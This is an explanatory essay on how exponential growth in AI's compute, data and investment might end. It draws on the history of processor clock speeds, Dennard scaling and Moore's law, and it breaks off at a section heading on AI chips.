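# How exponential growth in AI's compute, data and investment might end

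## What goes into AI, and in what ways can its growth end?

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are mathematical functions with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a model, developers use a cluster of specialised chips to work through a large body of examples and adjust the parameters little by little, until the model predicts the examples well. Training therefore takes calculations, known as compute, as well as data and the money to pay for both. All three inputs have grown exponentially for over a decade.

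AI's inputs cannot keep growing exponentially for ever. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI's inputs. The largest buyers have been raising their spending by about 70 per cent a year, and at that rate the total would exceed today's gross world product in about nine years. Growth will slow before then. An input can level off, it can fall, or another input can take its place while AI systems keep improving.

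### Compute, data and money

Compute can mean either the work that goes into one model or the capacity to do such work. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Capacity is harder to add up, because chips differ widely in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The H100's rated peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, though real performance can be lower. The database's totals are estimates, since chip companies seldom publish exact sales, and most could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

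The unit of data is the token (a word or part of a word) for language models, the picture for image models and the clip for video models. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) points out that dataset sizes are therefore comparable only within one domain. Epoch AI lists about 11 billion data points for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025.

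Token counts leave out a newer kind of data, the tasks used in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, were told that a typical task costs $200 to $2,000 to build. They also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task. There is no common unit for tasks and tokens, so a dataset can stop growing in tokens while the developer buys more data overall.

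Spending on AI is usually measured in two ways. One is the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that build data centres on the largest scale. This capex was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on course for about $770 billion for the year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The other is what the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, spend on compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Adding the two measures would count some money twice, because cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and the developers' rent pays for the hyperscalers' capex.

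### From money to a training run

Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and that servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning it. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life, at about $8.5 billion. That rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

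Construction takes about two years at this scale, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in all by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. A halt in orders would therefore affect developers only after a delay.

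AI developers divide the computing capacity they rent between research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on compute for inference.

The compute of a single training run is the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieve. For large runs the share is usually 30 to 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, because chips wait for memory and for one another. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour, roughly the market rate in 2024. The bill is $480 million. At 40 per cent of peak 8-bit speed the cluster performs

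100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is a realistic size. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26.

The formula also shows that a developer can enlarge its runs without anyone making more chips, by running the same ones for longer or by taking a bigger share of the world's stock. Both have happened. Epoch AI attributes about 40 per cent of the growth in leading models' training compute since 2018 to larger numbers of chips, about a third to longer runs and the rest to faster chips. Growth in training compute and growth in the world's chip stock therefore need not slow together.

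### Why more input has made better models

Developers have kept buying more compute because the return has been unusually predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts the next token. Loss fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided that model size and data grew too. Each tenfold increase in compute thus cut the loss by about 11 per cent. Such regularities, called scaling laws, explain why the inputs had to grow exponentially, since each equal percentage cut in loss requires multiplying compute by the same factor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also notes that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero. A common later form of the law, set out in *From Approximation to Emergence*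 (2026), is L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below.

An early estimate of how much more data is needed as compute grows was too low. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a hundredfold increase in compute needed only about 3.5 times the data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, so the same increase in compute needs ten times the data. Their rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the $480 million run above would suit a model with 2.4 trillion parameters trained on 48 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers go well past 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run afterwards.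 Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

Algorithmic progress lets the same compute yield a more capable model. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If new methods halve the compute that a given capability requires, a developer with an unchanged cluster has twice the effective compute. The size of the yearly gain is very uncertain. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses that it is a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50, and suspects that better data accounts for much of it. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a factor of only 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed.

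The gain from better algorithms also depends on physical compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The paper estimates that 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it could account for by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from switching to transformers and rebalancing parameters and data. Both changes help more in larger runs. The paper extrapolated from very small models across about five orders of magnitude, so the percentage is uncertain. But if the pattern holds, a developer whose compute stops growing also loses part of its algorithmic progress.

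### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every equal stretch of time:

x(t) = x0·e^(rt)

Here x0 is the starting level, t is the time elapsed and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/r. If a quantity multiplies by 2.5 every year, r is ln 2.5, or 0.92, and the quantity doubles in 0.76 of a year, or about nine months. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has recently been doubling at about this rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis.

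The simplest curve for growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shape also known as a sigmoid:

x(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−t0)))

K is the ceiling and t0 is the inflection point, where x is half of K and the curve stops steepening. Long before t0, the formula is almost exactly an exponential with the same r. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − x/K), so a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90 per cent of its original rate, though it is only 3.2 of its original doubling times from the inflection point. With a doubling time of nine months, that is less than two and a half years. This small early slowdown is the main reason it is hard to fit logistic curves reliably to young trends.

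### Plateau, collapse and substitution

In a plateau, the yearly growth factor falls close to 1 and the quantity stays near the level it has reached. Steady trends often advance in jumps, so the factor has to stay near 1 for several of the old doubling times before anyone can be confident that growth has plateaued. For example, by Epoch AI's figures, AI chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

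In a collapse, the growth factor drops below 1, and the quantity falls well below its peak and does not return to it for years. If the quantity recovers the next year, the dip is only an interruption. A logistic curve never declines, so fitting one rules out a collapse regardless of the data.

Substitution means that one input or technology stops growing and another takes over its role, so the result keeps improving. To identify it, an analyst needs data on the old input, the new one and the result. The old input should flatten or fall, the new one should rise, and the result should stay near its earlier trend. If the result falls below that trend, the new input has made up for only part of the loss.

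The same history can therefore be classified in different ways. The speed of an H100 is a plateau, because it is fixed by the chip's design and has not risen since the chip came out. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue had dropped below 10 per cent by January 2026, when a successor, the B300, brought in the majority. Measured by that share, the H100 collapsed. For anyone who wanted computing power and did not mind which chip supplied it, this was an ordinary substitution.

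Whether "scaling" has ended depends just as much on which result is measured. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Both figures describe the same chips, but the two series could flatten at different dates.

### Flat spending is not flat compute

Spending per year and chips sold per quarter are flows. The chips in existence are a stock, which grows as long as more chips are added than retired, so it can keep growing after annual additions level off. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If a stock grows from 1 unit to 3 in a year, buyers have added 2 units. If they then add 2 units every year and retire nothing, the stock rises to 5, 7 and then 9 units. It triples again over those three years, but its annual growth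 slows from 67 per cent to 40 and then 29 per cent.

Flat spending does more than that, because the same money buys better chips each year. What a dollar buys has improved by about 30 per cent a year over the long run, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, and by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to its trends page. The table applies both rates to the same starting point.

| Year | Stock growth if additions stay flat | If spending stays flat and chips improve 30% a year | If spending stays flat and chips improve 49% a year |
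|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 87% | 99% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 74% |
| 3 | 29% | 49% | 63% |

The stock can keep growing even if the flow collapses. If buyers cut their additions from 2 to 1, the stock would still grow by a third in the first year. It would shrink only if owners retired chips faster than they replaced them.

Retirements eventually limit the stock of chips. If additions stay constant, the stock levels off at the yearly addition times the life of a chip. With additions of 2 a year and a life of five years, that is 10, or 3.3 times the stock at the start of the flat period. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals because the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock. That is a good reason only while growth is fast. When the stock triples every year, the last two years' chips are eight-ninths of it, but after three years of flat additions they are four-ninths.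 So a count of chips sold will overstate the number in service most when growth has stopped.

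## Why did processor clock speeds stop rising, and what replaced them?

A processor works in steps, and a clock signal sets the pace. At 3 gigahertz (GHz), the clock ticks 3 billion times a second. Performance is the clock speed times the number of instructions completed per tick, so for decades a faster clock made every program faster without any change to the software. Between 2000 and 2002, Intel doubled the clock speed of its Pentium 4 from 1.5 to 3.06 GHz. By 2005 the fastest version had reached only 3.8 GHz, and clock speeds stopped rising. Transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, kept getting smaller and faster after that, but the heat they gave off limited the clock speed.

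### How chips got faster without getting hotter

Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance. The power this takes is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the frequency of switching, which rises with the clock speed.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that dividing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor k leaves power per unit of area unchanged, a result now called Dennard scaling. Capacitance depends on the transistor's area divided by the thickness of its insulating layer. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. The smaller transistor also switches k times as fast, so the frequency can rise by k. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so it changes by a factor of (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, or 1/k².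 This reduction is offset by the k² times as many transistors that fit on the same area.

Manufacturers shrank dimensions by about 30 per cent every two to three years, which makes k about 1.43. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) compared this theory with the record of Intel's processors. Under the theory, frequency should have risen by 43 per cent per generation, but it had doubled. Designers had also added pipelining, which splits the work on each instruction into more, shorter stages so that the clock can run faster. *System Drivers* (2001), part of the industry's planning document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, attributed a 1.4-fold rise in frequency per generation to smaller transistors and another 1.4-fold rise to fewer logic steps per clock cycle.

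Chips were heating up even while voltage fell. In the trends Borkar used, each generation doubled the frequency, cut voltage by 30 per cent, raised switched capacitance per unit of area by at least 30 per cent and made chips 25 per cent larger. Together these changes multiply a chip's power by about 1.6. Processors had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

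A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Even when it is off, a little current leaks through. As designers lowered the supply voltage, they had to lower the threshold too, or the transistors would have switched too slowly. Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In Borkar's figures for a hot chip, each 100-millivolt drop multiplies the leakage by ten.

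Borkar assumed that the threshold voltage would start at 450 millivolts and fall by 15 per cent a generation, which would make a transistor of a given width leak about five times as much current each generation. The total width of the transistors on a chip was also growing by half, so the chip's leakage current would rise 7.5-fold. Because the supply voltage would fall too, leakage power would rise about fivefold, while under scaling theory the power used for switching would stay constant. Leakage that started at 1 per cent of switching power would therefore reach 5 per cent after one generation, 25 per cent after two and 125 per cent after three.

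In *Getting Gigascale Chips*, published in ACM Queue in 2003, Borkar argued that once leakage makes up about half of a chip's power, lowering the voltage further makes no sense because the extra leakage cancels the saving in switching power. The table shows how Dennard's calculations change when the voltage stays constant.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
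| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 |
| Frequency | k | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² |

With k at 1.43, power density doubles every generation. Even at a fixed clock speed, it still rises by a factor of k, or 43 per cent, so designers also have to leave more of the chip idle or give more of it to memory, which by Borkar's account has about a tenth of the power density of logic.

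Voltage nearly stopped falling. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) expected high-performance chips to go from 1.1 volts in 2005 to 0.7 volts in 2020, a fall not much larger than a single generation had brought in the 1990s. The leakage below the threshold remained, but engineers reduced a different leak, through the insulating layer under the gate. New materials cut it more than 25-fold in the 45-nanometre generation, according to Intel's Stefan Rusu.

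### Intel's reversal in 2004

In early 2002 Intel said the Pentium 4's design could reach 10 GHz, and that autumn it demonstrated a chip running at 4.7 GHz, according to a 2005 article on the hardware site AnandTech. Intel expected Prescott, the version it launched in early 2004, to reach 5 GHz and later derivatives to come close to 10 GHz. Prescott reached only 3.8 GHz, after numerous revisions. By then it gave off up to 115 watts, and leakage accounted for 35 to 50 per cent of that, close to Borkar's limit.

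In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its planned successor to the Pentium 4. It had also scheduled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 for the end of that year, but postponed it in August to early 2005 and abandoned it in October, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). Intel planned to get future performance gains from larger on-chip memory and from putting two slower processors on one chip.

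The limit on clock speeds was as much economic as physical. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006*, a heat loss of 130 watts required cooling that was too expensive for the mass market. Raising the clock speed also increased power consumption disproportionately, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage and power rises with the square of the voltage. For Tom's Hardware's *Intel Core 2 Extreme QX9770*, testers raised the speed of an earlier Intel chip, the QX9650, by 27 per cent, from 3.0 to 3.8 GHz. Its power consumption rose by about 50 per cent, from just under 73 watts to as much as 110.

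### What the forecasts missed

ITRS published a new edition every two years, with contributions from more than 800 people across the industry. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) gives the clock speeds forecast in the 1999 edition. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a talk by the chair of the ITRS design group, gives those forecast in the 2001 edition. The table compares these forecasts with those from the 2005 and 2007 editions, in GHz.

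| Forecast for | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | – | – | 73.1 | 12.4 |

The oldest forecast for 2005 came closest to the Pentium 4's 3.8 GHz. Later editions were less accurate, and the most optimistic one was published a year after Intel gave up on 4 GHz. Its forecast for 2007 was 9.3 GHz. At the end of that year, Intel's top desktop processor, the QX9650, ran at 3.0 GHz, and even IBM's unusually fast Power6 server chip ran at only 4.7 GHz.

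The 2005 figures went wrong because ITRS derived them from transistor speed alone. It assumed that the chip would do a fixed amount of work per tick and that clock speed would rise with transistor speed, by 17 per cent a year. This could not work with the voltages and power limits in the same document. ITRS expected the clock to become 14 times as fast between 2005 and 2020, while the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.7 volts. By the power equation, a chip that switched the same capacitance at every tick would use 5.7 times the power. But the maximum allowed power rose only from 167 to 198 watts. Designers would have had to cut the switched capacitance by almost 80 per cent, on a chip of the same size with far more transistors.

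ITRS had identified the power problem by 2001, but its clock forecast did not take account of it until 2007. *System Drivers* (2001) gave three reasons why frequency would stop doubling every generation, all concerning the limits of pipelining and of the clock signal. A separate passage on power management warned that continuing existing designs would exceed the power limits of chip packages by a factor of more than 20 by the end of the roadmap. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) cut the forecast growth rate from 17 to 8 per cent a year, which was still too high, to keep chips below an affordable 200 watts.

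The roadmap was partly a forecast and partly a guide for suppliers to what the industry would need. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in producing it. Contributors called a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet a "red brick". An ambitious target can be useful to suppliers even if the industry misses it. But readers who take such targets as predictions will learn late that a trend is ending, because the targets are based on the assumption that someone will solve the open problems in time.

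Individual engineers gave better warning. Dennard's 1974 paper had noted that leakage below the threshold voltage would not scale. Borkar calculated in 1999 that processor power would rise from 100 watts to about 2,000 by 2010 if trends continued, or to about 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling. He concluded that power would become the main limit on performance. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Patrick Gelsinger of Intel also named "fundamental power limitations" as an obstacle, a year before the company talked of 10 GHz.

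These warnings were right about the constraint but less clear about what would have to change. In 1999 Borkar proposed restricting the size of chips to hold them to 100 or 200 watts, and did not suggest that clock speeds would stop rising. By 2003 he was recommending several processors per chip and expected leakage to become unacceptable beyond the 90-nanometre generation. Prescott, Intel's 90-nanometre Pentium 4, ran into trouble within months. The industry therefore had about five years' warning of the limit, but only about one year's warning of when it would take effect and how chips would have to change.

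### Several cores instead of a faster one

Manufacturers could still put more transistors on each chip (a trend covered in the next section), but using them to build one bigger processor was inefficient. Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, holds that performance grows with the square root of a processor's complexity, so doubling the logic yields about 40 per cent more performance. Borkar estimated in ACM Queue that two smaller processors, or cores, could instead yield 70 to 80 per cent more.

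Using more cores also saves power if they run more slowly. ITRS gave the example of replacing one core with two that run at half the frequency and half the voltage, which can do the same amount of work for a quarter of the power, since 2 × (1/2)² × 1/2 = 1/4. A designer can instead keep the power constant and get more work done. In a 2006 talk, *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, Sam Naffziger of AMD estimated that two cores at 85 per cent of the original voltage and frequency would deliver 1.7 times the performance for the same power. By the power equation alone, both would have to fall to 79 per cent, giving 1.6 times the performance.

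Both calculations depend on a voltage that can still be lowered. Naffziger pointed out that if a chip already runs at its lowest working voltage, doubling the cores means halving the frequency to stay within the power limit. The total amount of work then does not rise. Multicore chips only partly overcame the end of voltage scaling, and much of their later improvement had to come from smaller transistors with less capacitance.

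The larger problem was software. A second core helps only if a program can divide its work, and most programs have a serial part, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If a share s of the running time is serial, N cores speed the program up by a factor of

S = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

A program that takes 100 seconds on one core might spend 10 of them on serial work, which can't be split between cores. Naffziger considered 10 per cent a typical share. Eight cores would cut the other 90 seconds to 11.25, for a total of 21.25 seconds. The program would run 4.7 times as fast, 41 per cent short of the ideal of eight. A thousand cores would bring the total to 10.1 seconds, and no number of cores could get it below 10. A clock eight times as fast would have shortened the serial work too, bringing the total to 12.5 seconds, and further increases in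 clock speed would have kept reducing it.

Eight cores provide a smaller gain when the power budget is fixed. By the power equation, they use as much power as one core if each runs at half the frequency and half the voltage. The program then takes 42.5 seconds, and a wholly serial program takes 200 seconds, twice as long as before. Designers later reduced this slowdown by letting one core speed up while the others idle.

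AnandTech objected in 2005 that the 40 per cent performance gain from a bigger single core came in a wide variety of programs without any rewriting, while the 70 to 80 per cent gain from two cores came easily in only a few. Sun's Niagara processor could run 32 streams of instructions at once, but in Sun's own demonstration it was more than four times slower than a conventional chip on a single stream. Borkar, who favoured multicore chips, agreed that the hardware was the easy part and that programmers would have to change how they worked.

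Serial programs still gained some speed because designers got more work out of each clock cycle. Intel's Centrino laptop processor ran at 1.6 to 1.7 GHz and matched a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 on integer calculations, using 22 watts instead of 60 to 70. But the gains were slowing. The Pentium 4's performance on a standard integer benchmark improved by 108 per cent in the two years between the 1.5 and 3.06 GHz versions, and by only 43 per cent in the following two and a half years.

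### A plateau and an incomplete substitution

Clock speed growth ended in a plateau. Speeds fell from the Pentium 4's peak of 3.8 GHz to around 3.0 GHz when designers deliberately returned to shorter pipelines, but that drop was too small to count as a collapse. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, a desktop processor from 2024, reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, 63 per cent above the Pentium 4's peak almost two decades earlier. The old trend would have brought at least six doublings in that time.

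Extra cores made up for stalled clock speeds better in some programs than in others. Databases and scientific simulations already ran as many parallel streams, so they lost little. The performance of programs with long serial parts fell below its earlier trend and stayed there. The switch to multiple cores was quick. The 2001 roadmap had already assumed several cores per chip, and Intel was selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005, within a year of dropping the 4 GHz Pentium. If engineers had not already worked out such a design, the same limit would have held computing back much more.

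AI training involves little of the serial work that limits speedups under Amdahl's law, so developers can spread a single run across 100,000 chips. An H100 runs at less than 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of the last Pentium 4s, but it performs about a million 8-bit operations per clock cycle.

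## Has Moore's law ended?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It continued to hold after clock speeds stopped growing, but whether it has since ended depends on the measure. Transistor density is now on course to double about once a decade, and the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2012. AI chips' performance per dollar, however, still doubles in less than two years.

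### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in 1965. He predicted how many components a chip should have to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, but beyond some point defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that components were cheapest at about 50 per chip. This number had been doubling every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. The forecast came true, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The End of Moore's Law* that Moore had data on only four integrated circuits, with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components.

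In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke down the sources of the roughly 65,000-fold growth in the number of components per chip since 1959. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines allowed 32 times as many components per unit of area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "cleverness", mainly layouts that wasted less of the surface. A new type of memory chip wasted almost none, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

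Later versions of the law loosened the cost condition. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", whereas Moore expected the cost per component to fall by 90% in five years.

### Density, transistor counts and cost

Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing technology after a length, such as "3 nanometre". These lengths used to describe a real part of the transistor but are now marketing labels. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* therefore tracks the smallest area a transistor can occupy, which is the spacing between wires times the spacing between gates. On this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and slightly more slowly until 2009. The finFET, a new design in which the transistor's channel stands up from the chip like a fin, then prolonged the trend for about a decade, but progress has slowed markedly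 since 2020.

The plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, point to a further slowdown. Its 2-nanometre node, N2, entered production in late 2025. The next full generation, A14, is due in 2028 and will have over 20 per cent more logic density, according to TSMC. At a rate of 20 per cent every three years, density would double in about 11 years. A13, a refinement of A14, shrinks chips by only another 6 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*. *The end of Moore's Law?*, by Henry Kressel for the OECD, reports a similar estimate from industry sources, who expected density to double over ten years.

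Progress in memory has slowed even more. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that main memory (DRAM) has cost about the same per byte for over a decade. It also says that manufacturers can no longer shrink the cells of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, though this is slightly too strong, since TSMC and Intel both advertise a density gain of nearly 20 per cent for their newest nodes.

Transistor counts have held up better because manufacturers can use more silicon. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and its B200, from 2024, has 208 billion. But the B200 is two chips joined together, each as large as the production equipment allows, as Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally explained in a talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). Each chip has only 30 per cent more transistors than an H100.

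The cost per transistor stopped falling first. It used to drop by about 30 per cent with each generation, but it has been flat or rising since the 28-nanometre node of 2012, according to figures from Google's Milind Shah in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Reports on the newest node conflict. The consultancy Simon-Kucher projects a price of about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, against $20,000 at 3 nanometres. PhoneArena cites a later report of $22,000 to $24,000. If the new wafer holds 20 per cent more transistors, each transistor would cost 25 per cent more at $30,000, the same at $24,000 and 8 per cent less at $22,000.

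Customers are buying the new transistors anyway. By July 2026 they had completed four times as many designs for N2 as for the 3-nanometre node at the same stage, according to *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026). Smaller transistors still save electricity. TSMC (2025) promises that A14 will use up to 30 per cent less power than N2 at the same speed, which matters to a data centre with a fixed power supply even if the transistors are no cheaper.

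### What it cost to keep the trend going

Chip density kept doubling, but each doubling took more research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay does not count as more research. By this measure, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had about four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore had to grow by about 7 per cent a year, doubling every ten years.

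A commentary on an earlier draft, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objected to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. The draft estimated that the number of researchers had grown by a factor of 25, which seems modest by comparison. The objection to the wording is fair, but sustaining exponential growth in density still required an ever larger research workforce.

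Factories have become more expensive too. Under a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Brooks put the cost at about $7 billion, and Tom's Hardware more recently put it at $20 billion to $30 billion for the most advanced plants. TSMC has budgeted over $65 billion for three factories in Arizona, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). A machine for printing the finest patterns costs more than $100 million, and Simon-Kucher expects a successor in the early 2030s to cost over $700 million.

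Manufacturers can recover such sums only if sales grow too, and most have stopped trying. Simon-Kucher counts a dozen companies making leading-edge chips in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. Whether Moore's law continues now depends on a few companies and on customers, increasingly AI developers, who will pay for small improvements.

### Predictions that came too early

Experts have announced the end of Moore's law many times:

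- The final edition of the ITRS, the industry roadmap whose clock-speed forecasts had been so far off, came out in 2016 and expected transistors to stop shrinking in 2021.
- *Arch2030* (2016), a research agenda for computer architecture, described the demise of classical scaling as imminent and saw no clear path to continue it.
- *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), written when 10 nanometres was the newest node, expected shrinking to stop "in a few more generations" and investment in manufacturing to fall drastically. Four generations later, shrinking continues and factories cost more than ever.
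- In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered the law dead, while Intel's Pat Gelsinger held the opposite view, according to an encyclopedia entry on doc.surf. Each position suited the company's business, since Nvidia sells chip designs and Intel was trying to sell manufacturing.

Density growth slowed around 2020, close to the date in the last ITRS, but contrary to these predictions it did not stop. One reason is that a limit on one design need not apply to the next. When flat transistors could not shrink any further, manufacturers switched to finFETs, and at 2 nanometres they have replaced finFETs with transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides. Igor Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reviews earlier cases in which engineers got round a supposed limit.

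The ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), has also pushed back its projected date for lines 8 nanometres wide, from 2028 to 2033. The delay somewhat overstates the slowdown, because engineers have found other ways to save space, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. According to Soft Machines, the last big step in the 2023 edition comes in 2031, when manufacturers are due to stack one transistor on top of another, doubling the density. After that, the roadmap projects more layers but no further shrinking.

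### Jumping from one technology to the next

Some computer scientists argue that exponential growth in computing can survive the end of any one technology. In their account, each technology follows an S-curve, and companies switch to a new one when the old one approaches its inflection point. The speed of computers grew exponentially for most of the twentieth century while the hardware changed from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The argument holds only if the rest of the computer keeps up with its chips, programs have enough parallel work to occupy them, and the number of users grows fast enough to pay for the next generation.

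Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best recent test of Moore's law. They contain many simple calculating units and leave out much of the circuitry that speeds up serial programs. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on software for simulating gas around black holes, reports that a single core of a conventional processor has improved by only about 9 per cent a year since 2008, while GPUs improved by 40 per cent a year between 2006 and 2023. Over 15 years, those rates produce a 3.5-fold gain for the single core and a 160-fold gain for GPUs.

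The gains came in tasks made up of many similar calculations, such as graphics, physical simulation and the matrix multiplications that make up most of AI's computation. Serial programs, which run one step at a time, gained almost nothing. Some chips built for narrower tasks achieved even larger speedups. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally cited one that speeds up a step in assembling genomes by up to 15,000 times.

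Moore's law had held such designs back. Brooks recalls several unconventional computers that failed because ordinary processors overtook them within a few years. Once ordinary processors were improving more slowly, a specialised chip could keep its lead long enough to repay its design cost. The end of one trend therefore helped start the next, as the argument about technology jumping would predict.

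But GPUs are a new way of arranging silicon transistors, and they are made in the same factories as other chips. A more complete jump would replace silicon, but no replacement is ready. According to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), processors made from semiconductors a few atoms thick have about as many transistors as the Intel 4004, a chip from 1971. If that number doubled every two years, it would take about 40 years to reach 2 billion. Progress might be faster if manufacturers can use tools developed for silicon. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) makes a similar case for carbon nanotubes, which manufacturers can deposit at temperatures low enough to avoid damaging the circuits underneath. Neither technology is as close to use as multicore processors were when clock speeds stalled.

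### Can AI chips repeat their gains?

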